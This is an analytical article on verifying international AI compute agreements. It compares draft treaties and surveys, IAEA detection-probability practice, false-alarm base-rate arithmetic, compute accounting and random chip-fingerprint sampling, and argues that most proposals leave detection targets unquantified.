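# Why proposals for verifying AI compute agreements seldom state detection probabilities

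## What a detection probability is and what a complete target looks like

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in number of chips. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which makes compute one of the few ingredients of advanced AI that outsiders can hope to count. Since 2023, a number of researchers have suggested that governments agree to limit it. Each party to such an agreement would need a way to check that the others are complying, and a verification proposal is a published plan for doing this. Most of these proposals describe what monitoring must detect, but few give figures for how likely detection must be or how often false accusations may occur.

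In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart would ideally have governments ban dangerous AI development itself, but they judge that people currently understand the dangers too poorly for that to work. As a proxy, they settle for checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs.

### What an agreement would limit

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires monitoring of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and finds thresholds in four. The other four describe methods of checking but set no threshold. The lowest ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP and the highest at 10^27, a thousand times more. Two proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second.

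*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, proposes the lowest threshold for a ban. It would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also confine any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover groups of chips far smaller than those in giant data centers.

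A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported and opened to monitoring. A hidden site is a data center or store of chips that nobody has reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists cheating at each kind of site as a separate problem. A state might run forbidden work on declared chips or on an undeclared cluster, which could stand alone or sit inside a data center the inspectors already know about.

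Checking declared sites is quite different from finding hidden ones. At a declared site, the verifier knows where the chips are, can attach instruments to them, and can compare the readings with the owner's account. To find a hidden site, the verifier has to search through many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Those counts cover only buildings labelled as data centers. Many ordinary commercial customers, out of a population of millions, also draw 0.1 megawatts. A government can therefore learn almost nothing about its chances of finding a hidden site from a detection figure for declared ones.

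### Where to set the alarm

Detection probability is the chance that monitoring raises an alarm within a stated time when a violation of a stated size is under way. The false alarm rate is how often, per test or per unit of time, monitoring raises an alarm when there is no violation. Statisticians write the probability of a false alarm as α and the probability of missing a violation as β, so the detection probability is 1 − β.

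Suppose an instrument at a data center reduces each day's readings to one score for how much the activity resembles forbidden training. Permitted work averages 50 and forbidden training averages 80. Daily scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The verifier picks a threshold and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

| Alarm threshold | Detection probability per day | False alarm rate per site per day |
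|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 16% |
| 70 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.13% |

Lowering the threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest operators, because the two curves overlap. The verifier can improve one rate without worsening the other only by moving the curves further apart or making them narrower. Averaging scores over four days halves their spread if the days vary independently. A threshold of 65 then gives 99.9% detection with about 0.1% false alarms per four-day test, but the verifier has to wait four days for each result. A cheater can bring the curves closer together by mixing the training with permitted work. If it mixes in enough to lower its average score to 60, the chance of an alarm at a threshold of 70 falls from 84% to 16%.

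Experimenters set real alarms in much the same way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that an AI chip draws and scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the stretches in a calibration recording of permitted work, and also tried settings from 1% to 10%. Setting a threshold this way requires no examples of cheating, because anyone can estimate a false alarm rate by watching honest operation for long enough. To estimate a detection probability, someone must also act out the violation, or at least assume what it would look like.

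The unit of a false-alarm rate matters as much as the percentage. Kimpson's continuous monitor scores a new, overlapping stretch every second, so a 5% rate per stretch would flag 180 stretches in each hour of honest work. Kimpson therefore starts an alarm only when three out of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold, and measures false alarms by how many start per hour and by the share of time spent in alarm. "5% false alarms" without a unit could refer to any of these quantities, and some would cause far more trouble than others.

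### One violator among 1,000 sites

Even with the unit settled, 5% is a larger number than it looks. Take 1,000 monitored sites, one of which is breaking the agreement, and test each site once with 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate. The violator contributes 0.9 alarms on average. The 999 honest sites contribute 999 × 0.05, or about 50. The chance that any given flagged site is the violator is therefore

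0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 0.018

which is less than 2%.

The problem is the low base rate, the share of sites that are cheating. When so few sites cheat, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms from honest sites than true ones. Raising the detection probability to 100% would only raise the chance that a flagged site is the violator to just under 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, since that chance is 8% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 47% at a rate of 0.1%. Counting the alarms doesn't help, because the verifier would expect 50 of them, give or take about seven, even if there were no violator.

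The tests still narrow 1,000 candidates to about 51, with a 90% chance that the violator is among them. A site that raised no alarm now has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the violator, down from 1 in 1,000. How useful this is depends on what an alarm leads to. About 50 false alarms per round may be tolerable if an alarm prompts a second look at some records or a check by a different method, but if it prompts a public accusation against a rival power, the agreement probably won't survive for long.

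A thousand sites is about the right order of magnitude, since an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers exceed 10 megawatts, although not all of them house AI chips. If an agreement covered sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, the same 5% false-alarm rate could flag 500 to 1,500 honest sites in every round.

US agencies face this arithmetic when they screen staff with lie detectors. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency makes the test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, including those eight. If it adjusts the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches just two spies. Fienberg's committee at the US National Academies found neither outcome acceptable, even assuming that none of the spies had tried to beat the test.

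### The nuclear yardstick

Nuclear inspectors have worked with numbers of this kind for decades. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency's model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives their aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that an advisory group found four terms in that objective that needed numbers, and proposed provisional values for them in 1977: the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability.

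The significant quantity fixes the size of the violation. The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass.

In the 2001 edition, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. It should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on a state's path to weapons material. The table gives the quantities and conversion times from the 2022 edition and the timeliness goals that the 2001 edition set for planning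 inspections.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals in the last column applied to states where the IAEA had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity. For other states, it could allow more time. Cochran found the top two rows puzzling because a state could finish its bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors could take a month and still meet their goal.

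The 2022 glossary defines detection probability as the probability of being able to identify an event such as the diversion of one significant quantity. Inspectors choose a level in advance and plan their sampling around it. The common levels are 90% (high), 50% (medium) and 20% (low); the 2001 edition listed only the high and low ones. The achieved probability can fall short of the chosen level, because an inspector may select a falsified item and then fail to recognise it as false.

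The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. The IAEA generally sets it low because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy: the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example, and the 2001 edition gave 5% or less as the usual value. Inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant according to its books with the material they can account for, and typically treat the gap as significant once it exceeds two or three standard deviations of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 2 kg and the threshold is three standard deviations, or 6 kg, inspectors would detect a diversion of 8 kg of plutonium 84% of the time. In a plant large enough for the standard deviation to reach 8 kg, the threshold would be 24 kg, and they would detect the same diversion about 2% of the time.

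In *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (1983), the IAEA explained that it used its 5% false alarm probability only to work out sample sizes. The true probability was far lower because inspectors followed up each anomaly to exclude innocent causes. The IAEA also acknowledged that it could quantify only the detection that came from accounting for material. It had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals added, so it could not give an overall detection probability for a typical plant. The choice of values was also partly a policy matter, because nobody can derive an acceptable risk from physics.

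### Why the percentage needs the other three numbers

The IAEA's sampling formula shows how much depends on the size of the violation. To decide how many items *n* to check in a store of *N* items, an inspector calculates

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

and rounds up. Here β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that a cheat would have to tamper with to collect the significant quantity. The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible.

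If a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a cheat who wants 8 kg must empty four of them, so D is 4. The inspector has to check 88 containers for a 90% chance of detection, 32 for 50%, and only 11 for 20%, which partly explains why anyone would accept the low level. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If 1 kg is the amount that matters, the cheat needs to tamper with only one container, and an inspector who checks 88 has a 44% chance of picking it. The same inspection is therefore less likely to detect a violation because the violation is defined differently. Getting back to 90% would mean checking 180 containers.

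Detection probability also depends on the period it covers. If a monthly inspection has a 20% chance of catching an ongoing violation, and the inspections are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve in a year catches it is 1 − 0.8^12, or 93%. Which figure matters depends on how long the violation lasts.

The time needed to complete an AI training run can vary enormously with the number of chips used. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, which could fall entirely between two monthly inspections. Sixteen H100s running at the same rate would need about five years.

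Without a false alarm rate, finally, any detection probability is available for free. An alarm that never switches off catches every violation.

A complete detection target specifies the size of the violation, the time allowed for detecting it, the detection probability and the false alarm rate. The IAEA's 2022 glossary comes close. Its example of a performance target is a required detection probability for the diversion of one significant quantity within a period of time, with the false alarm probability chosen separately. A hypothetical target for compute might be to detect a training run of 10^24 FLOP at a declared site within 48 hours of its start, with 90% probability and at most one false alarm per site per year. Governments could argue about every part of that target. Across 1,000 sites, it would permit nearly three false alarms a day. The search for hidden sites would need a separate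 target, because inspectors would not know when the 48 hours had begun.

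## What the proposals specify and what they leave out

Proposals for limiting AI compute are either draft agreements, which set out what states may do, or surveys, which describe ways to check compliance but leave the rules to others. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four of each, and only the draft agreements set compute thresholds. Omitting a detection probability is harder to excuse in a draft agreement than in a survey, because anyone drafting an agreement has to decide what would violate it.

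### Limits in the draft agreements

The four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and three publications from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between upper limits, above which an activity is forbidden, and lower limits, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

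| Draft agreement | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters forbidden above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

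Miotti and colleagues would require licenses for clusters starting at the peak speed of about 100 H100s and forbid clusters above the equivalent of 10,000. Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher.

The same inspector with the same instruments would have a different detection probability under each of these limits. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a month to reach 10^25, and eight years to reach 10^27. An inspector who visits once a month would usually miss the first run, would see the second about once, and would have about 95 chances to notice the third.

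A cap on cluster speed implies a deadline for detecting a violation, though none of the limits in the table states one. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10^19 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the 10^27 FLOP at which they ban training. Under Aguirre's limits, the same calculation gives 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Inspectors would have at least that long to catch a run before it reached the ban, if the operator used a single cluster and respected the cap. An operator who could combine ten such clusters would need only 12 days under Aguirre's limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues' limits, as Koopmanschap and Barten record them, include no cap on speed, so an operator with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak could pass 10^25 FLOP in three days.

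Two of the drafts also cover post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues would forbid it above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however much compute it uses. To check compliance with that rule, someone would have to test the model before and after the change, because an inspector couldn't tell from the number of operations whether its capabilities had increased. Detection would depend on how well the tests measure capability.

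Koopmanschap and Barten also record which verification methods each proposal includes. By their count, Scher and colleagues' draft has six kinds of method for locating hidden sites, including satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers, and Miotti and colleagues' has three. The drafts by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre have none, so there is no method in them for which a probability of finding hidden sites could be stated. Both would track the production of new chips, which makes a hidden site harder to fill but does not find chips already in one.

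### What the surveys ask of monitoring

Three of the four surveys are in the table below. The fourth is *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it covers a wide range of methods but sets no threshold.

| | Wasil and colleagues | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
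|---|---|---|---|
| What monitoring must establish | No unauthorised data centers or training runs | Where AI chips are; that known chips are not doing a large training run; that model evaluations are authentic | Large-scale development and deployment follow the rules |
| Compute threshold | Left to the agreement | Left to the agreement | "Thousands" of high-end chips used for several months |
| Time allowed | Before the violator gains a meaningful advantage | Continuous monitoring where routine inspections are too infrequent | Checks at a frequency that the parties choose |
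| Detection probability | "Very likely" | Different aim: make a banned training run take over 100 times longer | Assessed for each method, but no figures given |
| False alarms | No rate | Inspectors look again if readings deviate "significantly" | Assessed for each method, but no figures given |
| Typical wording | "Early", "reliable" | "Strong", "feasible", "confidence" | "Robust", "confident", "plausibly" |

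*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for monitoring that gives early and reliable warning signs. Warning is early if others detect the violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage in advanced AI, and reliable if detection is very likely. These definitions cover the time allowed for detection and the probability of detection, but give no number for either. To turn "early" into a number of days, governments would have to agree on how soon a violation would produce a meaningful advantage. They could also read "very likely" differently, since a government that takes it to mean 80% would expect to miss one violation in five, compared with one in a hundred at 99%. The definitions also set no limit on false alarms.

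Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods: five that a government can use without the suspect's permission, three types of inspection, and two that rely on features built into chips. For each, they give precedents from other fields and a way to evade it. For example, customs officers could look for a surge in chip imports far beyond the known needs of a region's declared data centers. A cheat could evade this by making chips domestically or using older ones. Wasil and colleagues treat such a surge as a sign of non-compliance, but they do not say how large it would have to be, or how often honest companies import more chips than their declared sites need. An honest company might do so to stock up before a price rise, or to fill a building it has not yet declared.

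The proposals state that inspectors should be able to estimate a data center's computing reasonably well from its electricity use, but that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. They acknowledge that no single method is foolproof and propose using several in the hope that they will cover each other's gaps. Without a detection probability for each method, nobody can tell how much better the combination would be than the best single method.

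### A target for delay

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart set a numerical aim for the cost of a violation, but not for the probability of detecting one. They assume that a well-resourced state might try to cheat, and they want verification and enforcement to raise that cost by multiple orders of magnitude, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination.

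Slowing a prohibited training run gives inspectors more chances to detect it. If inspectors visit once a month and each visit has a 20% chance of noticing a violation under way, the three-day run of 10^24 FLOP has about a one in ten chance of coinciding with a visit and about a 2% chance of being detected. If other measures stretch the run to nearly ten months, the inspectors get nine or ten visits and their chance of detecting it rises to almost 90%. The aim of a hundredfold delay doesn't specify how often inspectors visit or how likely they are to notice a violation, and a government would need both figures to calculate a detection probability.

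Scher and Thiergart also rate individual methods by feasibility and by how many years of research and development they need. They rate a registry of who owns which chips "high" on feasibility and estimate that it needs less than a year. Re-running parts of a declared training run to check that the results match gets "medium" and one to five years. These ratings would help a government decide what to fund, but they are a poor guide to what a method would catch. Satellite imagery gets the same ratings as the registry, although Scher and Thiergart say it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others and may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. Measuring how heavily chips are used, which might separate training from ordinary use of a finished model, gets "medium" and less than a year, but they think a cheater could probably defeat it by making training about 20% more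 expensive.

For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart use what they call compute accounting. The owner of a data center shows what its chips have done, inspectors confirm as much of this as they can, and the owner then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart write of accounting for a "significant portion" of chip time, which can be calculated as a percentage with simple arithmetic once an agreement sets a threshold.

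Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agreement forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained share of the year's work has to stay below 10^24 / (1.3 × 10^26), or about 0.8%. The table repeats the calculation for the other bans and for a site ten times larger.

| Training forbidden above | Largest unexplained share, 10,000 H100s | Largest unexplained share, 100,000 H100s |
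|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100% | 79% |

Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the owner of the smaller site would not have to explain anything, because its chips could not complete a forbidden run in a year. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the owner of the larger site would have to explain 99.92% of its chips' work. "A significant portion" could describe that requirement or the 92% that the smaller site's owner would have to explain under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, although the first leaves 0.08% unexplained and the second leaves 8%. Scher and Thiergart had no particular threshold, so they could not have filled in such a table for a real agreement, but they could have said how small a share each method can leave unexplained, which does not depend on the threshold.

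### Assessments without figures

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues come closest to stating a full set of criteria. They assessed each method on its probability of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, its rate of false alarms, and its confidentiality, security, setup time and cost. They kept the methods that at least plausibly met all these criteria, along with others that would strengthen those methods. They give their results in words. For instance, they describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

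They also explain how a detection probability for a whole agreement would follow from its parts. They identify four ways to cheat:

- misreport what work the declared chips did
- openly declare work that breaks the rules, and hope nobody notices
- run undeclared work on declared chips
- use undeclared chips

A rational cheat picks whichever of the four kinds of cheating is least likely to be discovered, so the probability of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. If inspectors would catch three kinds 95% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, they would catch a rational cheat about 30% of the time. But Baker and colleagues point out that the safest way to cheat may be too expensive, and that a cheat may combine several small violations that each look harmless.

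One proposed safeguard against small violations that add up is a buffer. Each time inspectors split the problem in two, they could halve the size of violation that each part must catch. If there are four ways to cheat and an agreement forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, each check would then have to catch violations as small as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An instrument may therefore have to detect violations smaller than the agreement's limit, and a detection probability measured at the limit would be too optimistic.

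Baker and colleagues also explain why they specify only "thousands" of chips. A more precise number could mislead people into thinking that a specific quantity is known to be especially important, when a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. They suggest that policymakers set exact thresholds later and update them. This is a fair point about where danger begins, but a verification method still has to be tested on a violation of a definite size. If the chips were H100s at 40% of peak, "thousands" for "multiple months" could mean 2,000 chips for two months, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9,000 for six months, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both exceed the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a method that met Baker and colleagues' standard might still miss a run that the treaty forbids.

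Under the proposals, the parties could have declarations checked every few months or every few days. For most methods, checking faster costs proportionally more, and past some point it achieves little. If requests for clarification and political discussions take days, detecting a violation a few hours sooner may not help much. Comparing the cost of faster checks with their benefit is a practical way to set the time allowed for detection, but the proposals don't set it.

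### What happens to honest operators

A false alarm rate matters most to parties that intend to comply, since they would bear the cost of the errors. Baker and colleagues discuss one source of such errors in detail. In one version of compute accounting, the verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

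Efficiency is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The verifier has to assume a high value, because an operator that exceeded the assumed efficiency would finish its declared work early and could use the spare hours for something forbidden. But an honest operator with worse software then can't account for all its hours. If the verifier assumes 50% and the operator achieves 40%, the declared work explains only 40/50, or 80%, of the chips' running time. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained fifth of a year would be enough for a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be forbidden under the proposals by Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al.

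Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an efficiency operators can achieve in practice, instead of a large overestimate, and help weaker operators reach it. Both measures should reduce false alarms. The number remaining would depend on how much efficiency varies among honest operators. They report that efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work, hardware and software, but they give no distribution for the operators an agreement would cover, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from their account.

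Scher and Thiergart describe a related problem. Chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who treats the difference as suspicious will accuse honest operators, but always accepting it leaves room for 5 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work, five times the threshold for Scher and colleagues' proposed ban.

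In another proposed method, the operator briefly lets an inspector read its code while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic. Later, the inspector watches only the instruments and asks to see the code again if the readings deviate significantly from that baseline. A false alarm would therefore expose some of the operator's most sensitive information again. A company might tolerate that once a year but not once a week, so whether it accepts the method could depend on how large a deviation counts as significant.

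Responses to an alarm could also vary widely in severity. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to harshest. A verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site more closely or demand more intrusive access. It could then order a temporary shutdown of the suspect's clusters or impose partial penalties. An agreement could tolerate many mistaken requests for clarification but very few mistaken shutdowns, so each step may need its own limit on false alarms. Baker and colleagues do not set such limits.

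### Confidence is not a detection probability

The proposals most often use the word "confidence" in place of a number. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as ways to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten begin with absolute criteria, such as that no monitored facility violates the agreement and that inspectors find every existing chip above the threshold. They then relax the criterion for monitored facilities to preventing violations "with high confidence".

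Baker and colleagues remark, only as an illustration, that a verifier might consider 90% credence sufficient, meaning that it thinks there is a 90% chance that the other side is complying. The detection probability could be much higher or lower than 90%, because credence also depends on how much the verifier trusted the other side to begin with.

Suppose one government starts out 95% sure that its partner will comply. It meets the 90% standard before anyone installs a single instrument. Another government, which thinks cheating is as likely as not, uses a test with a 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate. If the test raises no alarm, the chance that the partner is cheating falls to

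(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

and the government is just over 90% confident. Both governments could truthfully report "high confidence" in compliance, one with no monitoring and the other with quite demanding monitoring. Engineers can't build an instrument to a standard of confidence unless someone also tells them how suspicious its users will be.

### How far "seldom" holds

The surveys support the claim that proposals seldom state detection probabilities. Wasil and colleagues ask for very likely detection without giving a percentage, Baker and colleagues assessed detection and false alarms without publishing figures, and Scher and Thiergart express their most ambitious aim as a delay. How much detection would be enough depends on the agreement, so a survey can reasonably leave out a target. The lack of performance figures is a more serious gap, because governments choosing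 between methods need to compare how much detection each would deliver.

The evidence on the draft agreements is less direct, because Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not cover detection probabilities or false alarm rates. It shows that all four drafts specify a size of violation and that three also limit the size or speed of clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that the existing proposals do not assess whether their methods would still work as the threshold falls. Estimating detection probabilities for violations of several sizes would have provided that assessment, so the drafts probably contain no such estimates, though a draft could still state one probability for one threshold.

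The way Koopmanschap and Barten chose their eight proposals may also make figures look rarer than they are. They included only works that describe concrete measures in substantial detail and left out those that introduce a single policy. Researchers who study one instrument are more likely to measure how often it succeeds and fails, as Kimpson did with the current a chip draws. Those who study one protocol can calculate how much checking it would take to catch a cheat, as Shavit did in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

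## The proposals that do give numbers

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many AI chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.) Two proposals from 2026 give figures other than detection probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI down, comes with an estimate of how much compute a cheater could hide. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say how far off an audit of a company's compute could be.

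### Sampling chips at random

Take a list of chips, a share *f* of which took part in a violation, and assume that an inspector who examines a guilty chip always recognises it. A chip picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − f. If inspectors pick *n* chips, the chance that they miss every guilty one is about

(1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of detection, the chance that a random sample contains no noncompliant chips has to fall to 5%. If a share f of the chips is noncompliant, inspectors need to check n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) chips. That is 299 chips when 1% are noncompliant and 2,995 when 0.1% are. Dividing three by f gives a good approximation.

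The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the list. If 1% of the chips are in violation, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the list has 100,000 chips or 10 million. The IAEA's formula for nuclear stores gives nearly the same number, 300 checks when 1,000 of 100,000 items are in violation.

But a cheater needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock that is, so the same violation gets harder to find as the world builds more chips. A thousand chips are 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.01% of a stock of 10 million, and finding one of them in the larger stock would take almost 30,000 checks.

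### Fingerprints on the chip

An AI chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one, so Shavit proposes making chips keep a record. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would freeze the chip and store in its memory a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model.

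Inspectors would check each selected chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would then have to produce the transcript behind each fingerprint. Inspectors would re-run parts of the transcript on a cluster that both sides trust and check whether they get the same weights. A genuine transcript shows how much compute and what data the training run used, and therefore whether the run broke the rules.

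The sampling formula needs two additions to fit this scheme. The guilty share depends on the size of the run:

f = H / (a × T × C)

Here H is the number of operations in the run, a is how many a chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips on the list. Some guilty chips will also carry no fingerprint yet. If a chip stores λ fingerprints a day on average, the chance that it has at least one after M days is 1 − e^(−λM), which is 95% for a rate of 0.1 per day and a period of 30 days. The number of chips to inspect over the course of the run, for a detection probability p, is then

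ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f × (1 − e^(−λM)))

The table gives some of Shavit's results for a 90% chance of catching a year-long run within 30 days of its end, if all the chips are H100s. GPT-3 and PaLM are language models from 2020 and 2022, and the two larger runs were projections.

| Size of training run | Checks per year, 1,000 chips | Checks per year, 100,000 chips | Checks per year, 10 million chips |
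|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The right-hand column matters most for an international agreement. A government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, and an inspector who looked at only one company would see a small part of it. Shavit therefore proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from that.

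Shavit calculates that catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip checks a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This comparison, which makes the scheme look affordable, depends heavily on the threshold. Under the same assumptions, a ban at 10^24 FLOP, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would take about 2.3 million checks a year and 2,300 inspectors. A ban at 10^27 FLOP, as in the drafts by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would take about 2,300 checks a year and two or three inspectors.

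### What the 90% covers

Shavit's 90% applies to runs at least twice as large as the threshold. A fingerprint from before the run crossed the threshold does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so the formula counts only fingerprints from the second half of the run. To catch runs just over the limit, inspectors would have to set H well below it and check correspondingly more chips. Shavit thinks missing a run less than twice the limit may not matter much, since models improve slowly with extra compute.

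The 30 days start when the run ends. By then the model exists, and Shavit acknowledges that its owner could copy it without anyone noticing. A verifier who wants to interrupt a run would again have to choose a smaller H.

Shavit's assumption that the cheater runs every chip at peak speed makes the estimate too pessimistic for inspectors. At 40% of peak, the same run would occupy 2.5 times as many chip-days, and the number of checks would fall from 232,000 to about 93,000.

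Shavit also examined two ways a cheater might try to avoid detection. The first is to use fewer chips for longer. If a run would occupy 20% of the chips for one inspection period, about ten checks give a 90% chance of detection. Spreading the run over 100 periods, with a hundredth as many chips, lowers that chance only to 87%, because inspectors make 100 times as many checks, though each is much less likely to succeed. The second is to use many chips so briefly that most never store a fingerprint. This makes detection easier, because more chips store one overall. A thousand chips running for 30 days would leave about 950 with a fingerprint, while 10,000 chips running for three days would leave about 2,600.

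### What it takes for granted

The calculation works only if every chip is on the list, because inspectors will never select an unlisted chip, however many checks they make. Shavit would build the list by monitoring the factories that can make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023) and recording each chip's owner from then on.

Many chips would be missing. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000. If 660,000 of them ran in one place at 40% of peak, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in under 11 hours.

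Some chips on the list would also have to be exempt from monitoring. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward on-chip method for distinguishing that work from AI training. Until someone finds one, the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor.

The other big assumption is that inspectors can tell what a chip did by examining it, which fails if the owner can forge a transcript. Shavit treats reliable checking of transcripts as an unsolved problem. The best methods at the time were rules of thumb, and other researchers had already defeated the original one. Inspectors would have some advantages, since owners would have to commit to a transcript before knowing how inspectors would test it, and inspectors could keep some tests secret.

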